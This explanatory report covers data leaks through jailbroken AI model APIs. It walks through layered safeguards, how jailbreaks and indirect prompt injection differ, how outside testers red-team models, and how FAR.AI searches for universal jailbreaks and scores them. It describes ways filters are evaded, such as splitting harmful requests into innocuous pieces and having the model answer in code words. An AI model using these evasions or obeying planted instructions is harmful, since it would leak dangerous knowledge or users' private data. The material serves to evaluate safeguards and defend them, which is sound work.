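# Data Leaks Through Jailbroken Model APIs: How Layered Safeguards Are Tested and Where They Fail

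## What is a data leak through a model API, and which safeguards stand in its way?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run large AI models on their own servers and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet and receives the model's answer. A data leak through a model API happens when an answer, or an action the model takes with a connected tool, gives information to someone who is not entitled to it. That information may be working instructions for a weapon, a phone number the model memorised in training, a company's internal rules, or another customer's order history.

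A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can add further protections around it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that most providers do so.

Most published tests of these layered protections concern dangerous knowledge. Timm and colleagues asked models for help with weapons and cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's own filters using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The layered tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models, cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Timm and colleagues' "data exfiltration" category contains requests for advice on stealing data, and no real records were at stake. Evidence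 about leaks of confidential data comes mostly from studies of memorisation and from application security. A filter's score on weapons questions is weak evidence of how well it prevents such leaks.

### The path of one request

An online shop might run a customer-support assistant on a hosted model. The shop is the operator, which writes the software and pays the bill. The company that runs the model is the provider, and the customer is the end user. The customer asks where a parcel is.

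The shop's software sends the question to the provider with an API key, a secret string. Anthropic requires a key on every request and uses it to identify the account that pays. The provider can't tell from the key who typed the question or whether the software that sent it belongs to the shop. OpenAI lets operators attach a safety identifier for each end user so that it can act against one abusive customer without affecting the rest of the shop's traffic, but the identifier is optional.

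The rest of the request is mostly text. It starts with the system prompt, in which the shop describes the assistant's job, followed by the conversation history and the customer's new message. Operators often write rules into the system prompt, but none of this text can block anything, so they rely on the model to follow the rules. The model receives all the text as one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data because it only predicts the next token.

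A safeguard that checks the conversation history relies on the caller to report that history accurately. By default, Anthropic's API keeps no memory between requests, so the caller resends the conversation each time. Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns attributed to its model need not have been written by the model.

An input filter, which is a classifier separate from the model, reads each request before the model answers and can block it. It works best on requests that look harmful. Because it runs before there is an answer to check, it can miss a harmful request that an attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks got past the input filter in the previous version of Anthropic's system.

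The next safeguard is the model itself, which its provider has trained to refuse certain requests. Whether it refuses depends on the whole conversation, including what it has written of its answer so far. But the model has no way to check the claims in that conversation, so it can't distinguish a customer who owns an account from a stranger who types the same sentence.

An activation classifier can read a model's internal signals, rather than its text, while the model generates an answer. In OpenAI's two larger GPT-5.6 models, a suspicious pattern pauses the output to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. Generation then stops or resumes. Timm and colleagues argue that such classifiers can be harder to evade than text filters because they are tied to the model's processing of what it is about to write. They still detect only the kinds of content they were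 trained to detect, and OpenAI has to train and tune them again for each model.

To find the parcel, the model has to look up the order record. It writes a tool call, a structured request that the shop's software carries out before returning the result to the model. Access control applies at this step. The shop's database can check which customer has logged in and return only that customer's orders, whatever the model asked for and why. If the shop has instead given its assistant one master login to every order, that check is gone and later safeguards have to make up for it. An egress control limits where software may send data. OpenAI lists egress controls among its protections for the model's own weights. On the shop's assistant, one could stop a tool call that would send an order record to an unknown server, but it would not stop the same record from appearing in the chat.

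The output monitor checks the answer during or after generation. If it reads only the answer, it misses content whose meaning depends on the question. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to answer in innocent-sounding code words, so the text looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request and did better in the company's tests. Checks like this take more compute, so Anthropic and OpenAI now both run a lighter screen first. At OpenAI, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks the answer against a list of threats.

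That design has a gap that a more accurate classifier would not fix. An answer containing another customer's home address belongs to none of those subjects, so the fast classifier would let it through even when working as designed.

After the model has answered, account-level monitoring searches the logs for patterns that no single exchange would show, such as hundreds of similar attempts from one account. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and it may restrict or ban them. David C recommends that operators log tool use and API calls as well as text, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed calls may expose it early.

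Logging an answer doesn't undo a leak, and how much this matters depends on what leaked. OpenAI worries relatively little about a single biology answer that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a ban partway through can still help. But if a person's medical record appears in a stranger's chat, the harm to that person is complete after one answer.

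These layers add protection only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that a detection model may fail in the same ways as the model it monitors. For this reason, OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

### Jailbreak, prompt injection, break-in

A jailbreak is an input, written by the user, that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a customer of the shop might word a message so that the support assistant explains how to make a toxic gas. The customer is the attacker here. The shop is embarrassed, but the people in danger have no connection to it.

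Prompt injection, in the narrower sense that distinguishes it from a jailbreak, means hiding instructions in content that the model reads. Suppose an attacker posts a kettle review containing hidden instructions for the assistant. When a customer later asks whether the kettle is any good, the assistant reads the reviews, follows the hidden instructions and sends the customer's address to an outside server. The attacker never talks to the assistant, and the victim is the user. NIST makes the same distinction, describing prompt injection as an attack by a third party that in many cases harms the primary user.

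However, people use the term "prompt injection" loosely. NIST calls the kettle case "indirect" prompt injection and reserves "direct" for attempts by users themselves to override the operator's instructions. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, defines prompt injection broadly enough to include a legitimate user's own input, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Statistics on prompt injection may therefore include attacks that others would call jailbreaks.

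Statistics on prompt injection incidents are limited. OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first among risks to applications built on language models, but it would not make the top ten by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to prevent it, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it.

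In an ordinary break-in, a thief finds the shop's API key in a carelessly published file and sends requests as the shop, with no need for clever wording. The account check correctly accepts the key because it is genuine. The key alone lets the thief use the model at the shop's expense, but not reach the order database, which sits on the shop's own servers and needs a different credential. This break-in is also simpler to remedy than an injected instruction, because the shop can lock the thief out by cancelling the key. A filter that blocks one wording of an injected instruction leaves, as David C points out, endless ways to rephrase it.

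These attacks can overlap. If a thief sends jailbreaks through the stolen key, the provider's monitoring traces the misuse to the shop's account, and the shop has to answer for it. Some leaks involve no real attack. NIST notes that when an application gives a model database rows or a PDF to summarise, a user can sometimes get the full text by asking for it. Whoever gave the model those records made the mistake, and a more jailbreak-resistant model would not necessarily prevent the leak.

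### Four kinds of sensitive information

What counts as a leak depends on who is entitled to the information, and the answer differs sharply from one kind to the next.

| Information | Example at the shop | Who is entitled to see it | Who is harmed by a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | The assistant explains how to make a weapon | Vetted specialists, for some of it; nobody, for the worst | The public |
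| Memorised training data | The assistant recites a private person's phone number from an old web page | The person concerned and those they gave it to; for protected text, whoever holds a licence | The person named, or the owner of the text |
| The operator's configuration and documents | The system prompt, refund rules, supplier contracts | The shop's staff, and anyone the shop chooses to show | The shop |
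| Other users' data | Another customer's address, orders or chats | That customer, and staff who need it for their work | That customer first, then the shop |

NIST classifies dangerous knowledge as "misuse enablement" and the other three as "privacy compromise", which also covers theft of the model's weights and design. Attackers often use the same prompting techniques for both, but a defence against one does not necessarily protect against the other.

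Some people have legitimate uses for dangerous information. OpenAI runs trusted-access programmes that give verified security researchers and life-science organisations some answers it withholds from everyone else, though it withholds the highest-risk help from them too. The provider decides who qualifies, and the text of a request is poor evidence of whether the sender does.

When a model has memorised training data, it is less clear who is entitled to see that data. A phone number on a public web page is not exactly secret, but its owner did not agree to have a model repeat it on request. OpenAI filters its training data to reduce the amount of personal information in it before training. NIST observes that models may also attribute an email address or similar detail to the wrong person, so a false "leak" can harm someone who never appeared in the data.

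Companies disagree about how secret an operator's configuration should be. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude models and does not try to stop people from extracting them. A shop might want to hide the limit below which its assistant approves refunds without question. OWASP advises operators to assume that outsiders can discover system prompts, developer instructions and tool descriptions, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Operators should keep passwords and other secrets out of them, and should not rely on hidden text alone to control who may do what.

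Other users' data is the hardest case for any filter that judges content, because whether a reply is a leak depends on who is asking. A shop can tell a customer "Your parcel is going to 14 Mill Lane", but the same sentence is a leak if it goes to someone else. The shop's login system identifies the customer, but the provider's classifiers may never receive that information. A subtler risk arises when several customers' documents are stored in one search index. SC Media reports OWASP's warning that an attacker may then be able to infer things about another customer's files even if the login checks work.

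### Why testers prefer the API

The customer in the shop's chat window controls little beyond the next message, while a tester with an API account also has the operator's control over the input. Timm and colleagues list five parts of the input that an attack can touch: the system prompt, the message history, the user's message, the tools (their definitions and the results they return) and any follow-up turns. Models tend to give the system prompt more authority than the user's message, and sometimes do the same for tool results. This control also helps honest testers run better experiments, because they can change a single field, hold the rest fixed and send the request again.

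The API can also return more than a chat window displays. NIST notes that some services report the probability of each word or let callers adjust how random the output is, and that withdrawing these options makes certain attacks harder but also disadvantages legitimate customers. Anthropic labels each refusal with the category of policy that triggered it, which is useful to developers but also to a tester sorting several thousand results.

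Attackers routinely collect thousands of results, because software can send requests all night. Timm and colleagues prepared 1,500 attack variants, 1,000 of them assembled at random, and ran them against leading commercial models. From the random set, they estimated the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak, a technique that works across most requests in a restricted domain, at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

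But a bare API account contains nobody else's records, which limits the leaks it can test for. A tester who wrote the system prompt learns no secret by extracting it, and there are no other customers' orders to leak. The API suits tests for dangerous knowledge and, to a degree, for memorised training data. Testing for leaks of the shop's contracts or its customers' addresses requires the shop's assistant with its tools and logins attached, or a faithful copy of that setup. This probably explains part of the imbalance in the published evidence, since anyone with a key can ask a model about weapons, but few outsiders have permission to attack a working shop.

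## Who tests these safeguards from outside, and what access do they get?

Anyone with an API key can attack a model's safeguards, but AI companies decide who gets to see how those safeguards work. They let some government institutes and contractors watch their filters operate in real time, while other outside testers get the same refusals as any customer. Almost all testers in both groups try to get the model to reveal dangerous knowledge, mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

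### Five kinds of tester

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gets some of the deepest access. When it tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, its internal policy on biological misuse and model versions with certain guardrails removed. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks answers. OpenAI switched off selected protections and account enforcement so testers could probe one part of the system at a time. The time UK AISI has had for testing has ranged from a short window around the launch of Claude Fable 5 to several rounds on GPT-5.6. It publishes some findings itself, and others appear in the developers' safety reports.

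Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. OpenAI has worked with CAISI on the security of agents, which are models that act through tools. That work relates more directly to leaks of private data, because an agent often has access to its user's accounts.

Developers contract outside firms to test their safeguards. Four such firms tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They used a special API endpoint that behaved like the product but also showed them the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI does not name the firms or describe what they found, and says only that it mitigated all their findings before launch. Anthropic names its contractors and publishes their hours and results, but, like OpenAI, it writes the public account itself.

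Non-profit organisations have more varied arrangements. FAR.AI published its own comparison of commercial models and named the weak ones. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic then published METR's findings, in which METR mentions one further source that it could not disclose. METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research and did not test whether jailbreaks get past the filters.

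A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a working attack. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), participants in an external bounty spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. A bounty can attract a wider range of attackers than one contractor employs, but the total doesn't show how many hours came from skilled people. Participants also often have to accept non-disclosure terms.

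Uninvited researchers use an ordinary account, have no inside knowledge and risk a ban. They can publish whenever they like, so their claims appear quickly and are hard to assess. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic disputed a public claim that a prompt had jailbroken the model, SecurityWeek reported. Fable 5 also passes sensitive requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an outsider who gets an answer about hacking has to establish which of the two models wrote it.

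### How access changes what a result means

If a tester needs four hundred failed attempts before one succeeds, an ordinary customer trying the same attack might well be banned before reaching that point and have to start again with a new account. When the provider has exempted the tester from bans, a successful attack provides evidence about the filters and the model's refusals, but not about account-level monitoring.

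Knowing how the safeguards work mainly helps testers find a jailbreak faster. A tester who sees the classifier's label after each attempt learns which safeguard stopped it, while a real attacker sees only a refusal and has to guess the cause. Six hours of testing with live labels could therefore take much longer without them. However, the jailbreak may work without this access once it has been found. If it becomes public, anyone with an ordinary account can try it, and the time needed to find it no longer offers any protection.

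Testers with access to a version of the model without guardrails can use it as a baseline to measure how much a jailbreak reduces the model's ability. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, so an answer that gets past every filter may still be useless.

An attack that works with one protection switched off can reveal a weakness in the remaining layers. Testers can claim to have beaten the product only if the attack also works with every protection switched on.

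A failed attack is better evidence of a strong safeguard when the testers could read the monitor's reasoning than when they had no such access. The strength of that evidence also depends on how long the testers tried and what they were trying to obtain.

### UK AISI's findings since late 2025

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from late 2025, Xander Davies described two years of work by a UK AISI team that looks for universal jailbreaks. The team had broken every model it had tested. Davies used the time each attack took as an admittedly rough measure of difficulty. One model took about ten minutes to break, and a model released six months later took more than seven hours.

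Those two times measure slightly different things. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes include no time for inventing one. But the team presumably had more experience when it attacked the second model. The safeguards probably improved a good deal, though perhaps not by the factor of forty between the two times.

The subject of the request made a similar difference. Davies reported that breaking the safeguards on a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Times for the latest models from different providers ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes these gaps to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more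 capable models were only slightly harder to break.

If Davies is right about the cause, a provider that wanted the same protection for personal data would have to build it separately.

In 2026, AISI researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check how well the final version held up because of a configuration problem in the system it had to test.

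AISI's tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had more mixed results. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the technique to harmful tool calls over several steps, but it did not get the model to complete a long malicious task. In a statement quoted by SC Media, AISI warned that these times do not measure the safeguards' relative robustness. The testing window was short, and AISI had to adapt its methods to long tasks during the tests. The two days for Fable 5 and the six hours for GPT-5.5 are therefore not comparable, even though both figures come from AISI.

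AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting its jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI changed the system. The testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. By the time OpenAI published its safety report in July 2026, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

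OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones. This suggests that OpenAI had been blocking particular attacks without fixing the weakness that allowed them.

FAR.AI's test, described in the previous section, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. This result and AISI's can both be correct. FAR.AI ran a prepared set of attack variants against several companies' models, while AISI's experts concentrated on one system and could see inside its safeguards. OpenAI may also have blocked some of AISI's techniques before FAR.AI ran its test, and the two organisations may have set different thresholds for "universal". A company that quoted only FAR.AI's result would overstate the strength of the safeguards to its customers.

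### Results on newer models

Three outside firms next attacked the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing them and sent over 6,500 requests. Each task required a working exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability, inside a sealed test environment. Anthropic reports that the firm found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

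Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one, the model had found and repaired a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only after a second, less capable model had supplied the decisive parts.

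Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the four exploits are weak evidence about Fable 5.1's safeguards, because the attacker gained almost nothing from the model. Giving the weaker model the same four tasks on its own would test this prediction directly.

The other two firms found less. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 200 questions, half harmful and half dual-use (having both legitimate and harmful applications), and got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions. In a separate set of 24 scenarios, its attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them, but never to produce a working exploit.

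OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and internal and external attacks. The company also checks that Astra withstands jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. These checks help prevent old weaknesses from returning, but AISI's warning about GPT-5.6 concerned new attacks of a similar kind.

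The most specific figure for Astra comes from OpenAI's own tests, in which the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company presents this as an improvement in the model's trained refusals, which are one layer of the system. An attacker who gets past them still faces the classifiers, so the remaining 8.5% is not the rate at which harmful answers reach users. The figure also doesn't measure how long an outside expert would need to find a new attack.

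Both companies have since released newer versions. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong. OpenAI's current model is GPT-6.2 Astra. Earlier results are only a rough guide to either model because companies adjust their safeguards between versions. For example, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocked it from doing so in compiled programs, where it considers attackers the more likely users.

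### Evaluators inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', rather than access for only a few days or weeks. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

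OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies have good reasons to want some control over the text. A detailed account of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers, and an evaluator with an employee's access may see customers' data. But a redaction can also remove details that readers need to judge a finding, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has. It would help if evaluators could at least disclose when a redaction has affected one of their conclusions.

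These agreements will not necessarily produce more jailbreak testing. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 concerned the model's abilities. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage by the model itself. An evaluator who stays inside a company could check something that a visiting tester rarely sees, such as whether staff act on account-monitoring alerts, but only if the agreed scope includes it.

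### Who chooses what to test?

A developer that invites testers usually tells them what to look for. OpenAI asked its four contracted firms to concentrate on universal jailbreaks for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so needing a new jailbreak for each one would greatly increase the attacker's effort. Universal jailbreaks are a sensible priority for cyberattacks but not for private data, because a single answer can cause all the harm.

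The developer also decides what counts as a break. Anthropic judged Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks against its own policy, which had become more permissive since Fable 5, so an output that counted as a failure under the earlier version could be permitted under the later one. Anthropic describes the disputed sessions in enough detail for readers to question its judgement. OpenAI says only that it mitigated everything its contractors found, so readers can't assess its decisions in the same way.

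The argument for accepting these conditions is that testers with privileged access find more, and AISI's work on GPT-5.6 supports it. AISI's team could see the classifiers' labels and the monitor's reasoning, and it found a universal jailbreak in every round. OpenAI published that result although it had little commercial reason to do so. A tester who insisted on complete independence and used only an ordinary account might have found none and left customers too confident in the system.

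But privileged access only helps testers search more thoroughly within their scope. Davies's ten-minute and five-hour figures came from the same model, so a developer could make that model look strong or weak by choosing the subject of the test. A failure found by a well-equipped tester is therefore convincing even if the developer set the scope, but a clean result applies only to the subjects and goals tested.

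Developers could reduce this problem by giving testers privileged access and letting them choose their own targets. Anthropic partly did this with Gray Swan, which wrote its own tasks, though they still concerned cybersecurity.

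## How do testers find a technique that works across many requests?

To find a universal jailbreak, testers need many candidate techniques, a varied set of harmful requests to try them on, and a consistent way to grade the answers. Timm and colleagues describe all three for the tests that FAR.AI ran on commercial models in June and July 2026. Their study covers only dangerous knowledge, but they report their own error rates in enough detail to interpret the headline numbers.

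### Assembling and screening the candidates

The team started with 67 building blocks, most of which it adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. It rewrote them because providers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks, while the mechanism behind an attack often still works in a new form. The blocks have four roles:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, and each can work as an attack on its own.
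- 21 augmentations add context that makes the model more likely to comply.
- 17 transformations change the form in which the content reaches the model.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the tester sends after the model's first answer.

A candidate consists of one core strategy, a selection of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. These rules allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly across the core strategies. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, then assembled another 500 by hand, favouring blocks that tend to work in practice. The red-teamer also had to use each core strategy equally often, so that no single favourite could dominate the set.

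The 360 test requests cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Half seek technical details so specific that they have little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. The other half openly state a harmful aim. As a control, the team sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. So when a candidate technique later succeeded on most requests in a domain, the jailbreak was almost certainly responsible.

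Running every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the team screened candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain. A candidate first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain and called a candidate universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%). With accurate grading, a candidate that works on three-quarters of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so that stage rejects few good candidates.

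### Grading the answers

The team used three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The first scored how fully an answer complied with the request, the second scored its relevance, and the third compared it with a checklist of harmful details. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the checklist. None of the graders checked whether the instructions would work, so a detailed but wrong answer could still count.

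To check the graders, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders' verdicts matched the human labels on 89% of them. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the answers that the humans considered failures as jailbreaks (8 of 354) and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks (58 of 246). These rates were calculated after reviewers looked again at the 84 answers on which humans and graders had first disagreed. Without seeing the earlier verdicts, the reviewers changed 18 human labels to match the graders. They did not recheck the answers on which the two had agreed, so the final rates probably make the graders look slightly more accurate than they are.

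The graders' false positives hardly affect the counts of universal jailbreaks, because a candidate that never worked would score about 2%, far below the 75% needed to qualify. Misses affect the counts much more. If the graders missed 23.6% of every candidate's successes, a candidate that worked on every request would score about 76% on average, barely enough to qualify. One that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually fail to qualify.

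The graders' errors also vary by domain. In cyber they missed 11.4% of genuine jailbreaks. If those errors were spread evenly, a candidate would have to work on about 85% of requests to reach the 75% mark. In biology they missed a third, so even a candidate that worked on every request would average only 67%. The errors can't be spread quite that evenly, because the expert pool produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. Still, the published counts are probably too low, and a count of zero is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber.

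The miss rate is unknown for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because, after the review, none of their answers was a genuine jailbreak. The 600 answers included 100 each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but all 246 genuine jailbreaks came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI's graders compare fairly well with others. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated graders with human votes on 596 answers. Three general chat models used as graders caught between 6% and 65% of the jailbreaks that people had identified. FAR.AI's graders caught 76%, though on different answers. Adding harmless-sounding text around an unchanged harmful answer reversed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time, and much of the effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start.

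Graders may also refuse to grade a response. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) avoided this by running its general-purpose graders on an uncensored model. FAR.AI used a commercial model, so refusals could explain some of its misses.

False positives seriously distort results when one flagged answer is enough to count as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) criticises the common use of this rule for attacks that generate many answers and keep any that the grader flags. At a false-positive rate of 2.3%, a batch of 100 failed answers has about a 90% chance of containing at least one false success, if the errors are independent. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correcting for false positives. FAR.AI's requirement of 54 successes on different requests largely avoids this problem.

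### What the search found

The four models' results fell into two groups. The counts below include any candidate that was universal in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
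| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No finds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No finds |

When experts chose the candidates instead of a random search, the share that worked rose from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. Across the two models and five domains, average success rates followed almost the same order in the random and expert pools, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems a good way to find a model's weaknesses, but it greatly understates how often a skilled attacker's attempts would succeed.

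The red-teamer reused a small set of effective blocks, so many of the 385 finds for Grok 4.5 are probably variations on the same few ideas. One good fix might stop dozens of them.

Neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The graders' misses and the provider's filters may both be part of the reason. The providers' systems blocked over 80% of plain biology requests, sent without a jailbreak, to each of the four models before the model produced any answer. But Grok 4.5's provider blocked none of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks.

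A separate ranking in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security company F5, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Newer Grok models may be much better, since F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Claude models.

### How much does a find cost?

Timm and colleagues calculated the figures of $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This implies that they spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

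FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what the $58 bought by describing an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. In the study, a find had to be universal in only one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no finds in biology.

An average cost per find is also not quite what an attacker would want to know, since one working jailbreak may be enough. Appendix B of the study estimates how much a methodical attacker would spend before finding the first one. This attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops any that succeed on fewer than half. Each survivor then has to pass a longer test, with a total of 103 attempts. That is enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the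 stronger one. In simplified notation, the formula is:

$$\text{expected cost} = c \times \left[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\right] \times \frac{1}{w} \times r$$

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt and *s* is the share of candidates that pass the eight-request screen, so the bracket gives the average number of attempts per candidate. A candidate passes both tests with average probability *w*, so the attacker has to try 1/*w* candidates on average. The last term, *r*, raises the cost when the successful candidates share many building blocks.

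Suppose an attempt costs five cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, one in 50 passes both tests, and *r* is 1.5. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per candidate and can expect to spend about $66. Without the screen, every candidate would need all 103 attempts, and the expected total would rise to about $386.

The redundancy term is debatable. If an attacker draws at random from a fixed pool, similarity among the working candidates doesn't change how long the first success takes on average. The term makes more sense as a guess about attackers who assemble their own pool, or about how many attacks would still work after the provider blocked one idea.

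With real prices and success rates, the formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. Using the formula instead of a simple average can change which domain looks weakest. Cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by simple average, at $24 per find, but the most expensive by the formula of the four in which the search succeeded, perhaps because the formula discounts near-duplicates and candidates with marginal success rates. The order of the models is more stable, with Grok 4.5 cheapest and Gemini 3.1 Pro second under every setting the team tried.

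All these figures cover only the attacker's API bill and leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts.

### What does finding nothing prove?

Suppose a share *p* of all random combinations would be universal against Claude Fable 5. The chance of missing every one of them in 1,000 independent draws is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

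A rate below 0.3% could still leave nearly 300,000 working attacks in a space of 100 million combinations. The bound also applies only to successes that the team's screening and grading would detect. If those checks missed half of the universal candidates, the upper bound would double to 0.6%.

The same calculation isn't possible for the expert pool, because one person chose its 500 candidates rather than sampling them at random. The pool's failure against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative, because it had a 77% hit rate against Grok 4.5. The test wasn't easier for these two models either, since the team ran them at a medium reasoning level in the first stage, and models are generally easier to jailbreak at lower reasoning levels.

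When testers find no universal jailbreak, Appendix B also converts that result into a minimum cost of about $14,200. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This claim is too strong because the formula estimates an average cost, and some attackers get lucky and spend less. At a success rate of 0.3% per candidate, an attacker has about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 candidates. The $14,200 figure is also the same for every model and domain where testers found no universal jailbreak, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

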